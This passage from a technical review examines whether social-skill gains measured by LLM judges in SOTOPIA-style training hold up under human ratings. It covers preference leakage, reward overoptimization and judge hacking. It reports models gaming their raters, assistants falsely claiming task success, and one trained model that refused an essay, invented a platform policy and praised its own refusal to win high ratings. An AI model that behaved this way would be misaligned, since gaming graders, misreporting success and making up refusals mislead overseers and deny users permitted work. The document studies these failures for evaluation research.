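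The excess is a separate question, and the data are slightly more informative about it because both raters scored the same conversations. Luck in the conversations therefore largely cancels out. No test of the excess appears in the paper, but a rough one is possible. If both raters' scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

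$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If $\sigma$ is again 2.5, the published correlations of 0.76 for the untrained model and 0.58 for the final one imply that the difference between GPT-4's rating and a person's rating of the same conversation has a standard deviation of 1.7 and 2.3 points, respectively. Averaged over 28 conversations, GPT-4 overrates the final model by 1.42 ± 0.85 points, which is unlikely to be chance. It overrates the untrained model by 0.36 ± 0.64 points, which could be chance. The overrating therefore grows by 1.06 points, with a margin of about 1.06, which is on the edge of significance.

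The fall in correlation is weaker evidence. A standard approximation, Fisher's transformation, converts a correlation into a quantity whose standard error depends only on the sample size:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For 28 conversations the standard error is 0.2. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives these intervals:

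| Model | Correlation with people, goal score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.88 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Cloning only | 0.73 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.93 |

The intervals for the untrained and final models overlap between 0.54 and 0.78. Models with overlapping intervals can still differ, but a direct test shows no significant difference here (p is about 0.24). The final model differs significantly from GPT-4 by the same test (p is about 0.03), though that is one of several comparisons a reader could pick from the table.

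### Improvements that GPT-4 underrated

The training selected conversations by goal score alone, and people confirmed only part of the gain on that dimension. On several others, they gave the small model more credit than GPT-4 did. These are the full method's gains over the untrained model, with the p-values for people's ratings:

| Dimension | Gain by GPT-4 | Gain by people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
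| Goal | 2.46 | 1.40 | 0.059 |
| Believability | 0.96 | 2.05 | 0.019 |
| Relationship | 1.36 | 1.91 | below 0.001 |
| Social rules | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.004 |
| Knowledge | 0.68 | -0.14 | 0.57 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Secrets | 0.18 | 0.00 | not given |
| Overall | 0.92 | 0.91 | below 0.001 |

People's ratings confirmed nearly all of the gain in the overall score. The main reason is that GPT-4 rated the untrained model too highly. It gave Mistral-7B 8.25 for believability, where people gave 5.25, which left less room for its rating to rise. The best evidence that the training really improved the model comes from dimensions such as believability, which played no part in choosing the training conversations.

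People also scored the partner, and here the results are odd. GPT-3.5-turbo received no training, yet its goal score rose by more than the small model's:

| Model tested | Its own goal score, by people | GPT-3.5-turbo's goal score, by people | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 2.89 | 2.98 | 5.87 |
| Cloning only | 3.55 | 4.86 | 8.41 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 4.29 | 5.55 | 9.84 |
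| GPT-4 | 5.25 | 3.64 | 8.89 |

Wang, Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the trained models more often reach agreements that satisfy both sides. The combined scores fit that reading, since the final model and its partner together scored higher than GPT-4 and its partner. But the final model's partner got the larger share, whereas GPT-4 got more than its partner. A small model that gives in easily would produce the same pattern. Whether this counts as social skill depends on the job, since a mediator should raise the combined score and a buyer's agent should raise the buyer's score.

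### Human scores after reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise for three small models based on Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained with cloning and self-reinforcement, as in *SOTOPIA-π*. The other two were trained with cloning and then reinforcement learning that rewarded single utterances, one for the goal alone and the other for goal, relationship and knowledge together. The cloned model was their conversation partner, and GPT-4o was the rating model.

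| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Reinforcement learning, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

From the first row to the last, the goal score rose by 0.97 points in GPT-4o's ratings and by 0.48 in people's, which is 49% as much. Most of the gain in people's ratings came from the switch to utterance rewards for the goal, which raised their score by 0.39 points and GPT-4o's by 0.37. Adding rewards for relationship and knowledge raised GPT-4o's score by another 0.60 points but people's by only 0.09.

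The sample, reported only in an appendix, is again 28 conversations per model, two for each hard scenario. Four internal annotators scored them, two per conversation, after resolving their disagreements on five practice conversations. They didn't know which training method had produced each character, but they may have been able to guess, because the final model's utterances averaged 77 words and the cloned model's averaged 37.

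GPT-4o's averages match, to the second decimal, the scores that Yu and colleagues report elsewhere for the full hard set of 140 conversations (ten pairs of characters per scenario), so they don't come from those 28 conversations. GPT-4o must also have rated the 28, since the table gives correlations, but its averages for them are missing. Some of the difference between the raters may therefore arise because their averages cover different conversations.

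There are no significance tests for the human scores. With the same guess of 2.5 points for the standard deviation, the difference between two averages, each over 28 scores, has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. The gain of 0.48 in people's ratings is well inside that margin. The gain of 0.09 from the extra dimensions is too, so the data can't rule out a true gain of 0.60 from them, or a loss.

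The correlation and the difference between the raters both rose, which is possible because a constant bias doesn't affect correlation. The rise in correlation may be due to chance, since the intervals are 0.40 to 0.84 for the first model and 0.73 to 0.94 for the last, and a direct test gives a p-value of about 0.08.

Yu and colleagues cite the human scores as evidence against reward hacking. They also had four other models rate the conversations: GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. All four gave the three-dimension model a goal score 0.56 to 0.90 points higher than the goal-only model's. The rated benefit of the extra dimensions therefore depended little on which model did the rating, but it almost disappeared when people did. The human scores suggest that reinforcement learning helped somewhat, but they give very little evidence that the extra dimensions did, although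 Yu and colleagues credit them with much of the gain.

The table doesn't include people's ratings of the model trained with cloning alone, although annotators scored it, according to the appendix. Without that score or one for the untrained Qwen model, nobody can calculate how much of the total gain from training would also appear in people's ratings.

### What the two experiments establish together

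Rating models gave higher average goal scores than people in all nine comparisons. In each experiment, the difference was largest for the model with the most training.

People agreed with the rating models much more on the order of the models than on the size of the gains. They ranked the three *SOTOPIA-RL* models as GPT-4o did, and the six *SOTOPIA-π* models as GPT-4 did, except that they swapped the cloned model and GPT-3.5-turbo. A rating model can therefore give developers some help in finding which of several training methods worked best, at least when the differences are large, but the rated gain is not a reliable measure of how much the small model has improved.

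The shares for single training steps run from 15% to 105%, so halving every rated gain would be unreliable, even though the two totals are 57% and 49%. With samples this small, the similarity of the totals is partly luck. The experiments also aren't fully independent, since several researchers worked on both and the annotators used much the same guidelines.

The correlation between the larger model's ratings and people's ratings fell during training in *SOTOPIA-π* and rose in *SOTOPIA-RL*, but chance could explain either change.

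### Newer human evaluations

Later work on trained social models has mostly asked people different questions. In the largest check, an audit of 100 conversations for *SocialRL*, automatic and human goal scores correlated closely. But Wang and colleagues don't report people's average score for any model, before or after training, so it is unknown how much of the 9.2-point gain people would confirm.

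For *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, three graduate students in linguistics jointly chose the best strategy and the best reply in 50 contexts from the hard tasks. They compared three versions of the small model. One was trained to plan and reply at the same time, one to plan first and then reply, and one to reply first and then plan. The students preferred the first version, which supports training the two skills together. The comparison doesn't show how much the training helped, because it included no untrained model or model trained only by behavior cloning. The students also judged single replies, so they didn't see whether a reply led to success.

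*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), which trains small models to reason about what the other character thinks, had people check the explanations given by its judge, GPT-5-mini. They found the reasoning valid in 93.3% of cases. This test is easier to pass than a comparison with people's own scores, because a reader who would have given a conversation a 6 can still accept a sensible explanation for an 8.

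Other experiments rely on earlier checks against people's ratings or have none. Wang, Li and colleagues developed AMPO, which trains a model to choose how much to reason. They justify using GPT-4o as the judge by citing the original SOTOPIA study, whose conversations came from models without this kind of training. They also use two other judges and acknowledge that nobody has validated those against people within SOTOPIA. Jiang and colleagues used only GPT-5 to judge their SOTOPIA results.

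*PsychAgent* (2026) introduces an AI counselor that learns from experience, and compares ratings by Gemini 3 with those of two people. On average, Gemini's scores were 0.02 points below one person's and 0.04 below the other's. However, it scored PsychAgent slightly higher than the first person did, and scored a competitor, TheraMind, 0.17 points lower. A rating model can therefore exaggerate a new system's lead even when its average bias is near zero.

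*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports larger errors in ratings of Japanese counseling sessions between AI counselors and AI clients. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all scored the sessions 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than an expert panel did on two of five measures. On four of the five, the difference between models and experts also depended on which version of the counselor they were rating. The results show that newer rating models can still be too generous, and by different amounts for different systems. They don't measure the effect of training on such ratings, because these counselors weren't small models trained on the judges' ratings.

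## Finding why ratings rise faster than skill

Rating models credited the trained small models with about twice the improvement that people did. The small models may have learned to produce things that rating models overrate, or rating models and people may simply use the 0-to-10 scale differently. It helps to write a rating $m$ as the true quality $q$ of a performance plus three kinds of error:

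$$m = q + e_{\text{chance}} + e_{\text{rater}} + e_{\text{shared}}$$

Chance error changes when the same model rates the same conversation again. Rater error is a bias specific to one model, such as scoring its own phrasing too highly. Shared error is a bias that most rating models have, such as scoring fluent text too highly.

In the emotional-support ratings by Huang and colleagues, repeated ratings by one judge differed far less than ratings by different judges, so chance was a smaller problem than differences between judges. The two kinds of disagreement were almost uncorrelated (0.05 over 2,565 comparisons), so a judge's consistency on a conversation is a poor guide to whether other judges would agree. Neither measure can detect shared error, which raises every model's score together. Detecting it requires comparing the ratings with something that doesn't come from a model, such as people's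 scores or the price in a sale.

### How selection picks up errors

A filter that keeps the highest-rated conversations keeps good ones and overrated ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, the top 20% are on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Their quality is above average by that amount times the correlation between rating and quality. With the correlation of 0.71 that Zhou and colleagues found between GPT-4's and people's goal scores, and people's scores standing in for true quality, this gives

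$$0.71 \times 1.40 = 0.99$$

standard deviations. The loss is larger in points, because error makes ratings more spread out than quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality behind a rating when the error $e$ is independent of quality and both follow bell curves:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid m] = \mathbb{E}[q] + (m - \mathbb{E}[m])\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

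The fraction equals the squared correlation, or 0.50 here. If the kept conversations average 3.5 rating points above the rest of the batch, they are only about 1.8 points better.

Whether the other half later counts as progress depends on the kind of error. Suppose GPT-4 gives Nora an 8 today but would give the same conversation a 6 tomorrow. Nothing she said caused the extra two points, so the small model can't learn to get them again. The final test uses new conversations with their own chance errors, which mostly average out. Chance error therefore wastes data, because the filter keeps some mediocre conversations and drops some good ones, but it doesn't inflate the result.

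A rating model's systematic errors depend on features of the text, and training can make those features more common. Suppose the rating model adds a point whenever a character ends by warmly restating the deal, and training raises the share of conversations with such endings from 20% to 70%. The average rating rises by half a point even if the deals are no better. If the same rating model evaluates the result, it adds the extra point again, and the half-point gain looks like an improvement in skill. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this amplification, in which an error that is rare in the original model's outputs becomes common after training.

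These two cases set rough limits for a small model that perfectly imitates its top-rated conversations. People should confirm the whole rated gain if all the error is chance, and half of it if all the error is systematic. In the two experiments, people confirmed roughly half, which is near the lower limit. But the calculation only covers selection among a model's own conversations, and most of the excess in *SOTOPIA-π* appeared during behavior cloning, when the model learned to write like GPT-4.

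### A taste for familiar writing

A small model could get higher ratings by learning to write like its rater, if models prefer their own style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Every judge favored its own answers, including some judges whose answers were among the weakest. Neither answer quality nor knowledge of who wrote the answer explained the effect.

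Self-preference is easy to overestimate, because a good model's answers may deserve the high rank it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a separate "gold" judgment of each answer's quality from the judge's score. A judge may also accept its own wrong answer just because the question is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checks whether the judge is equally likely to accept a wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

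In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of free text. When authorship was hidden, the judges showed no self-preference and even slightly disfavored their own selections. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Selections carry little writing style, so the result is consistent with style causing much of the self-preference in other experiments. If so, a small model could earn higher ratings just by sounding like the judge.

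### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, so each large model had two "students". The three large models then compared the students' answers to two sets of general questions.

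Let $W_{ij}$ be the percentage of comparisons that student $i$ wins according to judge $j$, where student $i$ learned from judge $i$. The preference leakage score for two judges is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but only 40% of the time when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and each judge favors its own student by 10 points, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. The score would be 0 if the two judges agreed completely.

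For Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% when the judges were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% when they were LLaMA and Gemini, and -0.1% when they were GPT-4o and LLaMA. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't detect a bias they share, and the last figure doesn't prove that GPT-4o and LLaMA are fair.

Li and colleagues then varied the connection between judge and student for GPT-4o and Gemini:

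| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model that had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers by a close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
| Answers by a more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| Four of the judge's answers shown in the prompt, with no training | -2.7% |

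The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' writing, so the preference doesn't require a judge to know that an answer came from its own student. A small classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote 82.4% of the answers. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics, and strongest in the smallest students, perhaps because they pick up format and tone more easily than substance.

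In *SOTOPIA-π*, Mistral-7B learned from GPT-4's conversations and GPT-4 evaluated it, as in the first row of the table. Self-reinforcement is closer to the fifth row, because GPT-4 only chose among conversations the small model had written. The percentage is higher in the first row (23.6%) than in the fifth (5.2%), which is consistent with the larger excess from cloning in *SOTOPIA-π*. But Li and colleagues tested single answers to general questions, so their percentages can't be converted into goal points.

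### Length, politeness and claims of success

Length is an obvious possible cause of inflated ratings because language models talk so much, but GPT-4's scores in SOTOPIA suggest that it didn't strongly reward length or its own style. GPT-4 used almost three times as many words per turn as people did. Zhou and colleagues noticed that it also always rephrased what the other character had said before answering, while people usually answered directly. Yet it gave people higher goal scores than it gave itself, and the believability scores were almost equal (9.10 to 9.15 for people and 9.25 for GPT-4).

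Length may still matter when a small model trains on ratings. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, the small model's utterances after reinforcement learning were twice as long as the cloned model's, though the extra words may have been useful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length when they train on preferences, and that correcting for length didn't stop the ratings from pushing training in the wrong direction.

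Politeness and stated agreement are harder to separate from success, because a successful negotiation usually contains both. Wang and colleagues evidently expected mistakes here, since their *SocialRL* prompt requires a quote confirming that the goal was met and instructs the rating model to count soft refusals and ambiguous endings as failures. These rules don't help when the partner agrees too easily. If Victor says he'd be glad to sell at $160, the rating model can quote him as confirmation, but nobody checks whether a real seller would have said it.

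People also mistake a pleasant conversation for a successful one. *GAUGE* (2026) studied assistants that carry out tasks for simulated users. Of the conversations that a human panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the task, almost the same as the 57.3% in the whole sample. Among the deliberately damaged versions, people gave the highest rating, 4.6 out of 7, to a type that stopped in the middle of the task.

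A third way to earn undeserved credit is to claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five models could distinguish real successes from cases where an assistant wrongly reported success. No combination of model and prompt had more than a 0.65 chance of ranking a random real success above a random false one, even when the judge had the full task specification. Guessing gives 0.5. In a second set of tasks, where the assistants wrote no closing message, judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of completion. In role-play, a character could exploit the same weakness by saying "so we're agreed" before the other character has agreed.

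This kind of error can grow even without training on the ratings. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), fifteen fixed evaluators accepted more failures from stronger agents than from weaker ones on the same tasks. One GPT-4o judge accepted 4.7% of one agent's failures and 17.9% of another's. A competent agent's failures look more like successes, so a rating model may overrate a small model more after training simply because the small model has improved.

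### Optimizing past the peak

Gao and colleagues showed what happens as a language model is optimized harder against a flawed reward. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the smaller models.

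They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score rises at first and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond it, the imitation's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point worked much like stopping earlier.

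Independent chance error can't produce this downturn, because in the formula for expected quality, a higher rating always means higher expected quality, even if the gain is smaller than the rating suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might be better within the range it learned from, so it keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

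The average goal scores people gave still rose in both social experiments, so those models had probably not passed the peak. One round of filtering also applies only mild pressure. A model that perfectly reproduced the top 20% of its conversations would have a KL divergence of $\log 5$, or 1.6, from the original model, while Gao and colleagues reached about 10 by picking the best of many answers. Online training has no fixed limit on this divergence.

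Newer experiments use a language model as the judge instead of a reward model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but rewarded them only for convincing a judge that didn't have the answer. In 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The judges' acceptance rates rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded them. In one pairing, acceptance went from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

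As a control, Wang used the same training recipe but rewarded correct answers instead of high ratings from the judge. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's ratings caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have been unable to learn much from this recipe whatever the reward.

Late in training, larger Qwen2.5 judges accepted fewer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, with the 1.5, 3 and 7-billion-parameter judges accepting 99%, 86% and 47%. Size alone wasn't enough to make a judge reliable, because two judges from other model families accepted 76% and 89% despite being similar in size to the largest Qwen2.5 judge.

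In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended instructions, which are closer to social tasks because they have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. Models trained with judges that scored without reasoning first reached nearly the maximum reward, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gpt-oss-120b scores rose too.

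The outputs behind that second result show that it was not a success. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, a trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, invented a platform policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. It earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b and from GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this model scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3.

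An ordinary agreement test would not have predicted the difference between judges with and without reasoning. On a fixed sample of answers, the best judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard almost as well as the best judge with reasoning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 against 0.89). The models in training then moved away from answers like those in the sample.

### Four degrees of independence

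The less an evaluator has in common with the source of the reward, the fewer errors can pass for progress:

| Arrangement | Example | Errors that can count as progress |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training rates itself | Self-rewarding training | Its own quirks and shared leanings |
| Its teacher supplies the ratings and evaluates the result | *SOTOPIA-π* | The teacher's quirks, including a taste for its own style, and shared leanings |
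| Another model evaluates | *Enhancing Social Intelligence* | Shared leanings |
| People evaluate | The human checks of *SOTOPIA-π* and *SOTOPIA-RL* | Leanings that people share with models |

In 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B using its own ratings of its responses. The model improved on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4, so its progress was not limited to its own ratings. *RLSR* also reported gains, but on problems whose solutions a model can check.

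*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that when a model judges answers by their plausibility, training can raise its acceptance rate without improving its accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, its acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The format for this test suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points.

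The difference follows from simple arithmetic. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts and $g$ the share of correct answers it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance} - a = (1-a)f - ag \le 1-a$$

A small model that often fails at social tasks gives its rater more chances to overrate a bad answer than one that usually succeeds.

A control experiment again suggests that the reward is the cause. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge accepted wrong answers no more often than before. The inflation also depends partly on chance. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, it appeared in only three of five training runs.

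Using the teacher as both rater and evaluator removes the small model's own blind spots but adds preference leakage. *SOTOPIA-RL* also uses one model for both roles, with GPT-4o labeling the utterances and judging the result.

Evaluating with a different model removes the effect of quirks that only the teacher has, but not of errors that the two models share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* suggests that these shared errors can be large. When Qwen's own verdicts were used for training, judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more wrong answers than before. Even a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to agree accepted 55% of wrong answers. Using that panel as the reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger Qwen judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

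Asking the judge to solve the problem before reading the answer reduced its acceptance of wrong answers to about 1%. This method doesn't work when Nora bargains over a bicycle, because the judge can't work out a single correct way to bargain and compare her words with it.

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, four other rating models confirmed the benefit of extra dimensions, but people barely did. A bias shared by the rating models could also explain this difference, as could chance.

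People are the most independent of the four evaluators, but they aren't neutral. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), human evaluators preferred replies written by a language model to replies written by other people in 66% of trials. If people and rating models both overrate polished replies, part of the gain that people confirmed may not reflect better social skills either.

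### When the scale explains the gap

GPT-4's ratings could rise faster than people's without anything having gone wrong, because people may use a narrower part of the scale. If most people score an improvement as one point when GPT-4 scores it as two, their ratings will rise half as fast even if both understand the conversation perfectly. If people were only stricter by a constant amount, the difference would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison.

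Noise in human ratings can have the same effect. Independent errors in people's scores cancel out over many conversations, but careless ratings don't. If a fifth of the ratings were random, every measured difference between models would shrink by a fifth. Huang and colleagues argue that human scores are not a gold standard for subjective conversations, because they vary with the rater's culture and because raters favor length and fluency.

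The scales do differ for believability in *SOTOPIA-π*, where the scores GPT-4 gave had little room to rise. For the goal score, we can compare the scales using two models that never trained on GPT-4's ratings. The difference between Mistral-7B before training and GPT-4 was 2.64 points in GPT-4's ratings and 2.36 in people's, or 89% as much. If the scale were the only problem, the trained model's gain of 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings should have been about 2.2 points in people's, but it was 1.40. On this estimate, the scale accounts for about a quarter of the 1.06-point gap between the two gains, and the rest is specific to the trained model. With only 28 conversations per model, this is suggestive at best.

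A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same small model on sales conversations, one on goal ratings and the other on the final price, and then compare versions whose ratings have risen by the same amount. If the rating scales alone explain the difference, people should see equal gains in both copies. If the small model has learned to exploit the rater's errors, people should see a smaller gain in the copy trained on ratings. The mathematics experiments had this kind of control, but no published SOTOPIA experiment seems to have included one.

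## Testing whether an improvement is real

A higher rating after training can reflect better social skills. It can also reflect familiarity with the tasks or the partner model, the rater's preferences, or luck in a small sample. Seven tests help to tell these apart. They run roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same source | The small model memorized its training tasks | It learned habits that suit only this kind of task |
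| Other partner models | It learned to handle one partner | It exploits a weakness most models have, such as giving in |
| A rating model from another family | It learned one rater's quirks | It learned what most rating models overrate |
| Another benchmark | The gain depends on one format or one style of scenario | The same judge makes the same errors there |
| Outcomes a program can compute | The rater saw success where there was none | The gain stops where results can't be counted |
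| Blind human ratings | Models share a preference that people don't | People and models overrate the same things |
| Conversations with people | The skill works only on simulated partners | Effects that appear after the conversation ends |

### New tasks

For *SocialRL*, Wang and colleagues used 1,773 synthetic *SOTOPIA-π* scenarios and kept 259 of them out of training. They also retrained Qwen2.5-7B with several earlier methods and tested every version on the 259 new tasks, each time with four partner models. One of these methods, ArCHer, learns from the final outcome of a conversation. DeepSeek-v4-flash judged whether the small model had achieved its goal. These are the averages over the four partners:

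| Model | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| ArCHer | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 42.3% |
| SDPO | 43.9% |
| Behavior cloning | 47.4% |
| *SOTOPIA-RL* | 48.6% |
| *SocialRL* | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5, for reference | 69.0% |

The earlier gains held up to varying degrees. Cloning added 5.1 points to the untrained model's success rate. *SOTOPIA-RL* added 6.3, so its reinforcement learning contributed little beyond cloning. SDPO had beaten cloning in its developers' own tests but scored 3.5 points below it in this comparison.

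A competing team may not get a method's best results when rerunning it, so these figures don't prove that SDPO fails. *SocialRL* also had advantages, because the judge was apparently the same model that had supplied its final reward, and the description of the experiments suggests that its model was trained with the same four partners used in the test. The ranking of the older methods is therefore more informative than *SocialRL*'s lead over them.

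Wang and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times, and the results usually varied by less than a percentage point. But the repeats used the same trained model and the same 259 tasks. With a different set of tasks, a success rate near 45% has a standard error of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{259}} \approx 3.1\%$$

Comparisons between methods are more precise than this, because all the methods were tested on the same tasks and differences in task difficulty partly cancel out. Still, the 1.2-point difference between cloning and *SOTOPIA-RL* is too small to rely on without a paired test.

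Testing on new tasks from the same source can't show that a skill is general. Samuel's input listed two arguments for the trip, and he used both. A small model that learns to repeat the arguments in its instructions will do well on any new task that supplies them, but may do poorly when a task doesn't.

### Other partners

Yu and colleagues tested their *SOTOPIA-RL* models on the hard tasks with five partners, with GPT-4o as the judge each time. The last column shows how far the full method was ahead of cloning:

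| Partner | Cloning | Goal reward only | Full method | Lead over cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 | 0.17 |

The full method led with every partner, as Yu and colleagues emphasize. But the lead was largest with GPT-4o and with the cloned model, which imitates GPT-4o. The training conversations also came from GPT-4o. With the three other partners, the lead averaged 0.44. With Claude as the partner, the full method's overall score across all seven dimensions was lower than cloning's (3.24 against 3.35). The version trained on the goal reward alone did worse than cloning with two of the five partners. So part of what the small model learned seems to be specific to dealing with GPT-4o.

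The *SocialRL* rerun shows a similar pattern. On the hard tasks, *SOTOPIA-RL* raised the goal score by 1.54 points when the partner was Qwen2.5-7B, the model it had started from. The gain was 0.65 with Qwen3-8B and 0.16 with GPT-5.5, and with Qwen3.5-35B the score fell by 0.15. The average gain over the four partners is 0.55, but readers couldn't tell from that figure alone that most of the gain came from the weakest partner.

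A partner that resists is probably a better stand-in for people than one that gives way, because people held out for what they wanted more than GPT-4 did in the original SOTOPIA experiments. If a gain disappears with stronger partners, the small model may have learned little more than to keep asking until the other side agrees.

### Another judge

Swapping the judge can take less work than swapping the partner, because a new judge can rate existing conversations. Yu and colleagues used five judges with the cloned model as the partner. The full method's lead over cloning was 1.05 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 1.49 with GPT-4, 1.29 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.92 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.86 with Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers conclude from the partner and judge swaps that there was no reward hacking.

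The five judges are not fully independent of the models used in training. GPT-4 is closely related to GPT-4o, which labeled the training data, and Qwen2.5-72B is a larger model from the same family as the small model. Only Claude and DeepSeek come from outside both families, but their ratings make it unlikely that the gain depends entirely on GPT-4o's quirks.

They can't exclude a preference that all the judges share. Suppose training changes the true quality of the conversations by $\Delta q$, the shared error by $\Delta s$ and the error specific to judge $j$ by $\Delta e_j$. The average gain reported by $J$ judges is then

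$$\bar g = \Delta q + \Delta s + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Delta e_j$$

Adding judges shrinks only the last term. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, the five leads average 1.12 with a standard error of about 0.12, so the sum of $\Delta q$ and $\Delta s$ seems to be known quite well. But a real improvement of 1.1 with no shared error would produce the same five numbers as a real improvement of 0.5 with a shared error of 0.6. If all the judges read the same conversations, any luck the small model had in them also affects all their ratings.

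Yu and colleagues define reward hacking as a gain that appears with only one partner, appears under only one evaluator, or doesn't carry over to people. They address the first two conditions by swapping the partner and the evaluator. For the third, they rely on human ratings, which confirmed about half of the gain over self-reinforcement. The raters read conversations between two models instead of taking part in them.

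Claude and Llama judges also rescored AMPO, the method that trains a model to choose how much to reason, with the same limit. Swapping the judge is most useful when the improvement disappears under a model from another family, because the gain was then probably a quirk of the first rater, and the developers have found this out for very little money.

### Another benchmark

AgentSense, with its situations from film and television scripts, tests whether a gain survives a change of source and format. These are the *SocialRL* results for Qwen2.5-7B, again averaged over four partners:

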